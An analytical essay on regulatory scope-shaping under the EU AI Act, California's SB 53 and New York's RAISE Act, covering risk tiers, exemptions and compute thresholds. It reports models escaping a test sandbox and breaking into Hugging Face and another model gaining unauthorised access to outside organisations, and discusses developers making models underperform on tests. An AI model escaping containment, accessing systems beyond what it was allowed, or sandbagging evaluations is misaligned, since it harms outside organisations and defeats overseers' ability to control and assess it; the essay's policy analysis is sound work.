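Experts also disagree with one another, so their judgments are an imperfect standard. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six people with legal training judged whether excerpts from technical documentation complied with the Act, with three people reading each excerpt. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They judged compliance, not risk tiers, but some disagreement about tiers is likely too. If two qualified lawyers put a system in different tiers, a provider that picks the lower one may simply be taking a defensible view.

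### Public bodies that report on themselves

Public agencies do not sell their systems, so they have less to gain from a low classification than vendors do. They may still want to avoid paperwork or criticism.

In December 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which will enforce the AI Act within the EU's own institutions, published the *High-Risk AI Systems Mapping Report in European Institutions, Agencies and Bodies*. Institutions took part voluntarily, according to EU Law Live's *EDPS published first mapping of high-risks AI systems in European institutions*. The EDPS found that they reported a "low amount of profiling" among systems that might fall under Annex III, and also examined their use of the Article 6(3) filter.

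That finding is worth checking, because a system that profiles people cannot use the filter, and Osborne Clarke expects that systems for recruitment, migration and law enforcement will usually profile people. The institutions may have few such systems, may define profiling narrowly, or may not have recognised it. An independent reviewer could test these explanations by examining a sample of the systems.

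According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, conducts risk assessments on a voluntary or consultative basis, and still has no complete inventory. The State Comptroller first criticised the city's oversight of its AI in 2023 and found in a 2026 follow-up that the city had only partly implemented the recommendations. The city replied that its latest annual report, in March, had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. Agencies may be reporting more fully, or they may just be using more tools.

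Agencies have no sales to protect, but their reporting is also incomplete, which suggests that some of the non-disclosure by private employers is ordinary neglect too. US federal inventories could provide a more precise comparison because they can list a use that an agency presumed to be high-impact and then determined was not, so a reviewer could examine both the presumption and the decision.

### Telling strategy from error

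Four kinds of evidence could help to separate the two.

| Evidence | What would suggest strategy | What exists for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes after a rule is announced | Descriptions change but the product and its use do not | One auditor's account from New York |
| Clustering at a threshold | Many more cases just below the line than just above it | No scale to plot for the EU's high-risk tier; possible for compute |
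| Different descriptions for different readers | A company promises customers what it denies to a regulator | Individual cases, such as Tesla's |
| Independent review of a random sample | Errors mostly lower the tier, especially where that saves the most | No published example for Local Law 144 or the AI Act |

Researchers could start on the first kind now. The appliedAI Institute finished its study before the Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026, so the study's descriptions could serve as a baseline. Researchers could revisit the same start-ups' websites to see whether "ranks candidates" has become "organises applications", and would need to check whether the product had changed too. Comparing the European websites with those for customers elsewhere would help to rule out changes in marketing fashion.

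The third kind will become easier in December 2027, when providers that use the filter must start registering their systems. Researchers could then compare each entry with the provider's advertising. A mismatch would mean that one description is wrong, but the cause could still be a lack of communication between two departments.

A random sample would be the most informative, because it could also measure how common misclassification is. Suppose independent reviewers classify 300 systems without seeing the tiers their providers chose, and find 40 in the wrong tier. If 21 were too low and 19 too high, confusion would be a good explanation. If 38 were too low and 2 too high, the providers' incentives would be a more likely cause, although a provider that has never heard of the Act will also treat its system as low-risk.

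Reviewers could check whether classification errors increase with the savings from a lower tier, as economists did with banks' estimates of loan risk. They would have to compare companies of similar size, because small firms without a quality management system save the most from a low tier but also have the fewest lawyers. More errors among these firms could therefore reflect strategy, ignorance, or both.

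The sample would also have to come from the market, not just the EU's register. Reviewers who sampled only the register would miss every product whose provider considers it outside Annex III, just as the Comptroller's review missed the employers that had published nothing.

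## Claiming an exemption: research, open source and internal use

A product can also be missing from the EU's register because its developer thinks the AI Act does not apply to it. The Act exempts some research and some open-source releases, and it may not cover a model that only the developer's own staff use. A developer does not have to apply for any of these statuses, so it decides for itself whether it qualifies, just as it chooses its own risk tier.

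### Research tools and unfinished products

Two provisions of the Act protect research. Article 2(6), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, exempts a system or model built and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Google DeepMind helped build a simulation of how a fruit fly walks and flies. It would probably qualify, and would stay exempt while biologists used it.

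Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model, including a commercial one, until its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. A company can therefore train a CV-screening tool and test it in the laboratory before the tool meets the high-risk requirements. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Lawmakers wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to Recital 25 of the Act. But companies could describe commercial work as research. Liane Colonna, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, raised this concern while the Act was still a proposal. *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), a seminar announcement from Aalborg University, summarises her argument that modern research mixes public and private bodies, and that a law that ignores this lets both use the exemption as a shield. Yew and colleagues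 cite her for the point that Article 2(6) does not clearly exclude commercial research.

They also expect some results of exempt research, such as datasets, to "leak" into products while managers ignore it. The product loses the exemption at launch, but its provider may have no proper records of data that its researchers collected years earlier, when no rule required such records.

The word "sole" limits the exemption more than the word "scientific" does. If a vendor gives its ranking tool to an employer as a "research pilot" and the employer uses the scores to hire people, research is no longer the only purpose. A pilot is harder to judge when no one sees the system's output. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* gives the example of a hospital that runs an AI system in the background on live patient data. This could count as real-world testing if the hospital is testing the system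 for its intended purpose, but purely technical checks might still be development.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memo from the safety organisation Apollo Research, borrows from EU chemicals law to separate scientific research from product research. That law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up production as product research. By analogy, training a model with a hidden goal to see whether auditors can find it would be scientific research, while finding ways to use AI chips more efficiently would be product research.

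Scale is a poor guide, though, as Pistillo partly concedes, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but still scientific. EU data protection law also counts applied and privately funded research as scientific. The distinction therefore depends mostly on purpose, which the developer again describes itself. A duty to publish results would give outsiders something to check. Some scholars think the exemption already implies this duty, but Article 2(6) does not mention publication.

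The exemption can also fail to cover the researchers it was meant for, as the title of *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) suggests. A university team that puts its experimental chatbot online for anyone to use may lose the exemption, because research may no longer be the chatbot's sole purpose.

### Tests that reached other companies' systems

In the summer of 2026, two incidents raised the question of whether a test is still exempt research once it harms someone outside the laboratory. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off, when the models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The escaped models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's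 AI Law*. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

The Commission's AI Office considered the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent the companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The Commission also asked for more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected EU-based organisations.

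The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December 2026. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to begin in December or January.

Lawyers had questioned in October whether the Commission had the power to act, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), quotes both sides. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when it escapes from a test. A Commission official replied anonymously that the Commission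 would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

Scannell has the better reading of "putting into service". The Act defines it as supplying a system for first use, to a deployer or for the provider's own use in the Union, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face. The exception for real-world testing does not help the Commission much either, because it fits a planned trial outside the laboratory better than an unintended escape.

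The Commission has a stronger argument if it focuses on what the companies did before the escape. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and Pistillo reads this duty as covering development before release. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, in which the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A court would have to reconcile that duty with Article 2(8), which excludes "any" research before release. But if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market when OpenAI tested it, Article 2(8) would not cover that part of the test.

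Both interpretations are defensible, and the dispute does not depend on either company having disguised a product as research. Under Scannell's interpretation, the Act does not apply at a stage when developers deliberately remove a model's safeguards. The Commission's interpretation could expose a developer to a fine for an accident in a test it ran to find dangers, which might discourage some testing. Limiting the Commission's powers to tests that affect outsiders, as the official proposed, would reduce this second problem, but the Act's text does not clearly set that limit.

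### What an open licence removes

The open-source exemptions are narrower, and they remove different duties for systems and for models.

| What the developer releases openly | Duties that fall away | Duties that remain |
|---|---|---|
| AI system outside the high-risk tier | Everything except the duties in the next column | Prohibitions and transparency duties |
| High-risk system | None | All high-risk duties |
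| General-purpose model without systemic risk | Technical documentation for authorities, documentation for companies that build on the model, and an EU representative for non-EU providers | Copyright policy and a public summary of training data |
| Systemic-risk model | None | All duties for such models |

A vendor cannot avoid the high-risk tier by releasing its CV-ranking software under an open-source licence, because Article 2(12) keeps high-risk systems within the Act. But the licence could help a vendor that uses the Article 6(3) filter to classify its system as not high-risk. That vendor must normally document its assessment and register the system. Read literally, Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems that are not high-risk from the Act, so the vendor could argue that it has neither duty. An authority could answer that it needs the assessment to know whether the exemption applies.

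Yew and colleagues complained in June 2025 that the Act did not define a free and open-source licence. The following month, the European Commission published guidelines that partly define one for models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model "without monetisation". The provider must also publish the model's parameters, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and information about its architecture and use. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* that they will guide enforcement.

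A licence that forbids commercial use appears to fail this test, because it restricts who can use the model. A licence that charges companies above a certain size appears to fail too. A developer that gives its weights away and sells hosting as an optional extra has a better case, since anyone can use the model without paying.

Open-washing means claiming the benefits of openness while giving the public little of value. Yew and colleagues count restrictive licences, sign-up forms and missing documentation as open-washing. They also include less obvious tactics, such as releasing a model that is too expensive for most people to run and leaving out the safety tools that would make it usable in the EU.

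The exemption is meant to encourage research, innovation and economic growth, and the Commission also values the transparency of open models. A restrictive licence undermines all these benefits, but it probably doesn't qualify under the guidelines, so a developer that claims the exemption anyway has misclassified its model. The two less obvious tactics can meet the conditions and still deliver few of the benefits, which would make them avoision.

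The cost of running a model seems a weak reason to refuse the exemption, since universities can rent hardware and competing companies can host the model for small customers. Missing safety tools are a more serious problem, because a small company that adopts the model may be unable to replace them.

The exemption is probably not a company's main reason for publishing a model, because it saves some paperwork and the cost of a representative, while publishing lets anyone copy the model. Yew and colleagues describe larger commercial motives, such as attracting researchers, getting outsiders to improve the company's technology and making a rival's paid product worthless. Waiving the representative does matter to regulators when the developer is outside the EU, because they may have nobody in the EU to contact. A developer loses the exemption if its open model is classified as a systemic-risk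 model, which gives it another reason to resist that classification.

### Models that never leave the company

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and a company could keep a model in-house permanently. Whether the AI Act covers this internal use depends partly on whether the company is using a model or a system.

For systems, the text is fairly clear that internal use counts, because putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A company that builds a CV-ranking tool for its own recruiters in Paris is therefore the provider of a high-risk system, even if it never sells a copy.

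The rules for general-purpose models apply only when a provider places a model on the market, but a model may meet that condition without leaving the company. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The duties do not apply to a model used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are unaffected.

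Under the Commission's guidelines, too, whether the rules cover a model depends on its task. The rules would probably not cover an unreleased model that a company uses only to summarise staff meetings. If the company used it to rank job applicants in Paris, the rules would cover it because hiring affects applicants' rights.

The hardest case is a model that helps build its successor. The company could say that this use is not essential, because its engineers could write the code themselves. That claim becomes less believable as the model does more of the work, but neither the recital nor the Commission's FAQ specifies how much help makes a model essential. On Pistillo's reading of Article 2(6), calling the work scientific research would not exempt the model if the aim is a better product.

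Pistillo argues for broad coverage of internal models. A company's most capable models are often unreleased, so excluding them could mean the Act covers weaker models but misses more dangerous ones. Useful internal models also normally run inside a system that gives them tools and data, which triggers the rule about integration. This is a good argument about the Act's purpose, but the recital's exclusion of purely internal processes counts against it, and Pistillo accepts that the question remains open.

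A developer can also avoid much of the argument by restricting where a model is used, for example by letting its staff in California use an unreleased model and blocking its office in Dublin. The Act can still apply to a foreign system if people use its output in the Union, as when the California team sends the model's research results to colleagues in Dublin. A company with no researchers in Europe would not have that problem. Whether the block counts as scope-shaping depends on what it achieves. It protects the Dublin staff from the model's mistakes but does little to reduce the risk from a model that could escape and attack computers anywhere.

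### Internal use under California's SB 53

In the passage Pistillo quotes, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. This duty does not depend on what counts as the market, so these developers cannot escape it by keeping a model from the public.

SB 53's duty to report incidents is much narrower. Developers must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. According to KQED, this covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore had no duty under SB 53 to report the Hugging Face break-in, whether or not its pre-release model had reached the Critical level in its own safety framework.

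A sensible reason to exclude evaluations is that testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and a developer that had to report every instance might test less. That reason no longer applies once a model has broken into another company's systems. Legislators could keep the exclusion for behaviour that stays inside the test environment and require a report, at a lower threshold of harm, for behaviour that does not. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work is not done.

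The public learned of the break-in because Hugging Face detected and disclosed it, and OpenAI then confirmed that its models were responsible. A victim with weaker security might have noticed nothing. OpenAI really was running an evaluation, so it fell outside the reporting duty without having to redescribe anything. But a less careful developer could call the first months of an internal deployment an "evaluation" and argue that it need not report what happens in them. The state would struggle to challenge that label because it might never learn of the incident.

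## Staying under a compute threshold

SB 53 applies to a developer only if it has used, or plans to use, more than a set number of operations to train a model. A company can lower its count by changing how it builds the model, though not by rewriting its sales material. Some ways of building it lower the count much more than they lower the model's abilities.

### What the thresholds trigger

The EU has two compute thresholds. Under the first, described in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. The threshold is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, because that is a narrow task.

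The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is for systemic-risk models. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

California and New York call a model above their 10^26 threshold a "frontier model". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires every frontier developer to publish a short transparency report when it releases such a model, and to report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and file a disclosure statement with the state. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California uses the same revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

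The revenue test also affects who can be fined. The main penalty clause in New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, names only large frontier developers.

### Estimating training compute

For many dense language models, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the European Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training run. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameter should change.

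- A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold.
- A model with 120 billion parameters and the same data takes 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

With 15 trillion tokens, a dense model crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N is the number of active parameters. Training a model that has 600 billion parameters but activates 40 billion per token takes about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP on 15 trillion tokens. That is less than the 70-billion-parameter model needs, even though the larger model can store much more. The lower figure is accurate because the chips perform fewer operations.

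A provider can also estimate its training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieved. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed, reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. The Commission counts all operations equally, so a provider cannot lower its total by training with less precise numbers.

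An estimate is acceptable if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A model that took 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP to train could therefore have an acceptable estimate of 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. A provider forecasting a training run could reasonably report that estimate, but one that has finished the run and knows the higher figure can't honestly do so. Providers must also document their method and assumptions, which would give an investigator something to check.

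### What enters the total

Under the guidelines' general rule, a provider counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the main training run (pretraining) and later training such as fine-tuning.

The compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by a model) counts toward the threshold unless the data is publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. If it merges several models or starts from existing weights, it must add the compute used to produce them.

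The Commission does not count compute used for tests of the finished model, failed experiments, or research that helps only by teaching the company's staff better methods. It also excludes the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers during training. These exclusions are sensible for ordinary research, but they leave room for argument about which experiments really failed.

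A provider can't restart the compute count by renaming each update, because the Commission treats everything the provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, both before and after release. This broad definition also helps providers whose models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. They have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and this grace period covers the model's whole lifecycle, so it appears to include later updates built on the same pretraining run.

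A different company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the limit is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

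The European Commission plans to review its guidelines as technology changes, but their official web page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, listed no revision as of April 2026.

### Choices that lower the count

| Choice | EU guidelines | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small model on a larger model's outputs | The larger model's training does not count | The same; the legislature repealed a clause on this |
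| Let the model compute for longer when people use it | Does not count | Does not count |
| Divide training among subsidiaries or contractors | Counts together if they work on the provider's behalf | Counts together if they act in concert |
| Let independent companies extend a model in turn | Each normally escapes if it adds no more than a third | Each escapes unless it uses more than 10^26 itself |

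The first choice is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "parent". Suppose a company trains a parent with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It then trains a student with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, two trillion of which the parent generated. Training the student takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the parent's two trillion tokens add 1.6 × 10^24. The student's total is 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, although the parent's is far above it.

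If the company published those two trillion tokens, it could arguably also leave out the compute used to generate them. Few companies would give competitors that much data to lower their count by 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but a provider just above the threshold might consider it.

Counting the parent's training compute in full would put a student with one billion parameters in the top tier just because its parent was there, however little the student had learned. But excluding that compute is too lenient when a student performs nearly as well as its parent, and Yew and colleagues note that developers have recently distilled such models.

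In the EU, distillation helps a company most if it never puts the parent model on the market. A company that sells both models still has systemic-risk duties for the parent. If it instead keeps the parent in-house and sells only the student, it can argue that it has no such duties for either, though whether that argument succeeds depends on how courts treat internal use.

New York's original law covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment the governor signed in March 2026 removed this clause, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. A distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. A company that trained the parent model above that threshold is still a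 frontier developer, and if it is large, it must manage the risks of using the parent internally. A different company that distils the parent's outputs has no duties under the law unless it also crosses the threshold.

### More computation at the time of use

Many models give better answers if they reason longer before responding. When a model with 70 billion parameters writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 500, it performs about 7 × 10^15 operations instead of 7 × 10^13. These operations don't count toward the training total under EU, California or New York law. A developer can therefore train a smaller model and recover some of the lost ability by having it reason longer.

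The developer usually has to train the model to reason well, and that training counts toward the threshold. California includes both reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). In the EU, the compute used to generate private reasoning also counts if the developer later uses that reasoning as training data.

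This route also costs money each time someone uses the model, so it is better suited to a company that solves hard problems for a few customers than to one that answers millions of simple questions. Most developers that sell long reasoning probably do so because customers will pay for better answers.

### Dividing the work

A company can't escape the EU threshold by having a contractor do half the training, because the Commission counts development done on the provider's behalf. If a consortium commissions a model and puts it on the market, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider. New York's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", and the revenue test includes affiliates, so shell companies are of little use there either.

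Independent companies that train a model in stages are harder to catch. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A second adds 2 × 10^24 and publishes the result, and a third adds another 2 × 10^24. The total is now 1.03 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, but neither later company added as much as a third of the compute already used. Under the one-third rule, nobody is the provider of a model with that total. The Commission could answer that the rule is only indicative and that the test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

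New York's law has a similar gap. It defines a frontier developer as a person that has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. If two unconnected companies each use 6 × 10^25 operations to train the same model, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 crosses the threshold, but on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer.

A contract can also shift responsibility to a customer. A developer outside the EU may license its model to a customer and clearly forbid its use in the EU. If the customer builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the European Commission regards the customer as the model's provider. The customer could then have systemic-risk duties for a model it didn't train and may know little about.

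Yew and colleagues suggest that developers could also spread training across many devices, so that the total compute becomes hard to measure. That excuse is weak if the developer knows how many parameters and tokens it used, because it can calculate the total from those numbers wherever the chips are. The excuse is more plausible if volunteers or customers train the model on data that the developer never sees.

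### Notice, rebuttal and designation

The two-week period for notifying the European Commission can begin before training starts. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects a provider to estimate the model's total training compute before the large pretraining run. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the notice must give the figure and explain how the provider reached it. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life.

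It can still be unclear when a plan is firm enough to report. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that a company give notice when it commits resources to pretraining. They also ask for more clarity on how certain a provider must be that it will cross the threshold.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The provider must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts based on smaller models, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model still poses systemic risk even with good safeguards.

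Because the comparison is with the most advanced models, the level of capability that counts as systemic-risk rises as they improve. A provider with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that performs far below the leaders can therefore lawfully argue to the Commission that the model should not be classified as systemic-risk, instead of adjusting its compute count. It must meet the systemic-risk duties until the Commission accepts its arguments, and must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

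The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in that tier. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons. The scientific panel had a chair and vice-chair by November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

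The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold covers distilled models and models that reason for longer, but only after someone notices them. Designation also carries little risk for the provider, because the duties for a model trained with, say, 9 × 10^24 FLOP begin only when the provider learns of the decision. A provider that crosses 10^25 FLOP is bound by the duties from that moment, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't notify the Commission. A cautious developer therefore has a reason to stop just short of the threshold, even if it expects designation later.

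Developers can also use capability tests for scope-shaping, either by reporting only the benchmarks on which a model looks ordinary or by deliberately making it underperform during tests. Yew and colleagues compare deliberate underperformance to the devices Volkswagen used to reduce its cars' emissions during tests. A provider that did this to win a rebuttal would be misleading the Commission, which could then reverse its decision. Selective reporting is harder to classify, because every developer has to choose some tests. Regulators can limit it by choosing the tests themselves and running some of them without the developer.

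### Are developers staying below on purpose?

Some well-known models fall below the EU threshold, but their developers had other reasons for making them that size. Meta's Llama 3, from April 2024, matches the first worked example, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens. Meta was not trying to avoid the upper tier, since three months later it released a version with 405 billion parameters and reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for it, almost four times the threshold.

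DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. The model was strong for its time despite this low count, but American export controls limited DeepSeek's access to chips, which gave the company a reason to use less compute regardless of the EU's rules.

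Companies usually build small models to save money. A model with half as many active parameters needs roughly half as many operations for each token, and a company running a popular service pays for those operations every day. Companies therefore often train a small model for much longer than its size alone would justify. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that for a fixed amount of training compute, a language model does best with roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. Llama 3 was trained on more than 200 per parameter. One of the unnamed models in the European Commission's annex has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter.

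These companies spend extra training compute to make their models cheaper to run, which raises their compute count for a given level of ability. A developer that wanted the most capable model below 10^25 FLOP would instead follow the 20-token rule and train about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens, even though the model would be expensive to run. A large dense model with little training data, just below the threshold, would therefore be more suspicious than a small one. A distilled model would not stand out in this way, because distillation lowers both the running cost and the compute count.

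Looking for a cluster of models just below the threshold, as economists did with French firms, would be difficult. Far fewer companies train models near 10^25 FLOP than employ about 50 people, and a 30% error in the compute figures could put many of those models on the other side of the threshold. Outsiders also often lack the figures. EU providers send theirs to the Commission through a confidential platform, and New York doesn't list training compute among the required contents of a transparency report. Some developers, such as Meta and DeepSeek, have published enough information to calculate it. For others, outsiders such as the research group Epoch AI have to estimate it from public information about the model and its hardware.

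A published count would be more useful if it included the names of any parent models. Researchers could then check whether developers had begun to sell student models just below a threshold while keeping the parent models in-house.

### Compute, capability or company

Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, defends training compute as a measure that regulators can use early and outsiders can verify. A developer knows roughly how much compute training will use before there is a model to test. The use of chips and electricity also leaves bills and records.

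The main objection is that compute is a poor guide to danger. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he wrote that small models could be "equally or even more dangerous", as News From The States reports. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which he signed a year later, still uses a compute threshold but acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* adds that the EU's threshold could lock in particular technologies and business models.

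A capability trigger would address the objection directly. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a proposal to combine several benchmark scores into one measure and compare it with that of a reference model chosen by the authority. This test would measure a distilled model's capability regardless of how little compute was used to train it. But an authority can run the test only once the model exists, and benchmarks become less useful over time. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asks for an optional capability test but warns that many benchmarks are saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum to be told apart.

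Another possible trigger is reach, meaning how widely people use a model. It would cover a modest model with hundreds of millions of users. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, it could also cover more providers and require regulators to become experts in harms such as bias and misinformation. A reach trigger could miss a dangerous model that has few users or has not been released.

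Rules can also apply to the company instead of the model. New York's original law came close to this. According to Cooley, it defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in total. A law could drop the link to a particular model and apply to any company that spends above some amount on AI development. Distilling a model or running it for longer would then not affect whether the company was covered, and dividing the work among subsidiaries would not help it avoid coverage if the law counted affiliates.

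A spending rule would miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model cheaply, and it would burden a large company that built only harmless ones. However, spending on compute would identify a new laboratory sooner than revenue would, since the laboratory may raise billions from investors and train a model above 10^26 operations before it has many customers. Under the present laws in California and New York, such a laboratory would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a safety framework.

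Compute thresholds work best when they prompt a regulator to examine a model and the model's capabilities then determine what happens next. The EU's rules come closest to this because they allow rebuttal and designation. They would work better if providers also had to report models distilled from a parent above 10^25 FLOP, so that the Commission did not have to discover them. California's and New York's definitions have no equivalent of designation, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations stays outside the frontier category even if tests show it is as dangerous as the models inside it.

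## Capability levels set by AI companies for their own models

A company's safety framework classifies models by what they can do, so it can cover a dangerous model that stays below every compute threshold. But judging a model's abilities takes far more discretion than counting operations, and the company that built the model makes that judgment.

### From threshold to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. In the table, a "hardened" system is one with strong defences.

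| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
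| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and to keep the model secure during development. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

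No test can safely measure whether a novice would succeed in making a biological weapon. OpenAI therefore tests related skills and sets an "indicative threshold" for each test. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work and a threshold of 80%. The model answered 63% correctly and refused many of the others. OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that refuses may still know the answer, which raised the score to 90%.

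OpenAI chose the stricter scoring rule. Astra passed three of the four tests for High biological ability, and OpenAI treated it as High, although it said laboratory studies might later change that conclusion.

Setting the thresholds also requires judgement. OpenAI writes that a threshold is difficult to set for three of its four current tests of Critical biological ability, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. On the fourth test, which involves predicting how well altered viruses package their genes, Astra scored 0.528, below the threshold of 0.6. The same score would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5, though OpenAI would still have had to weigh it against the other three tests.

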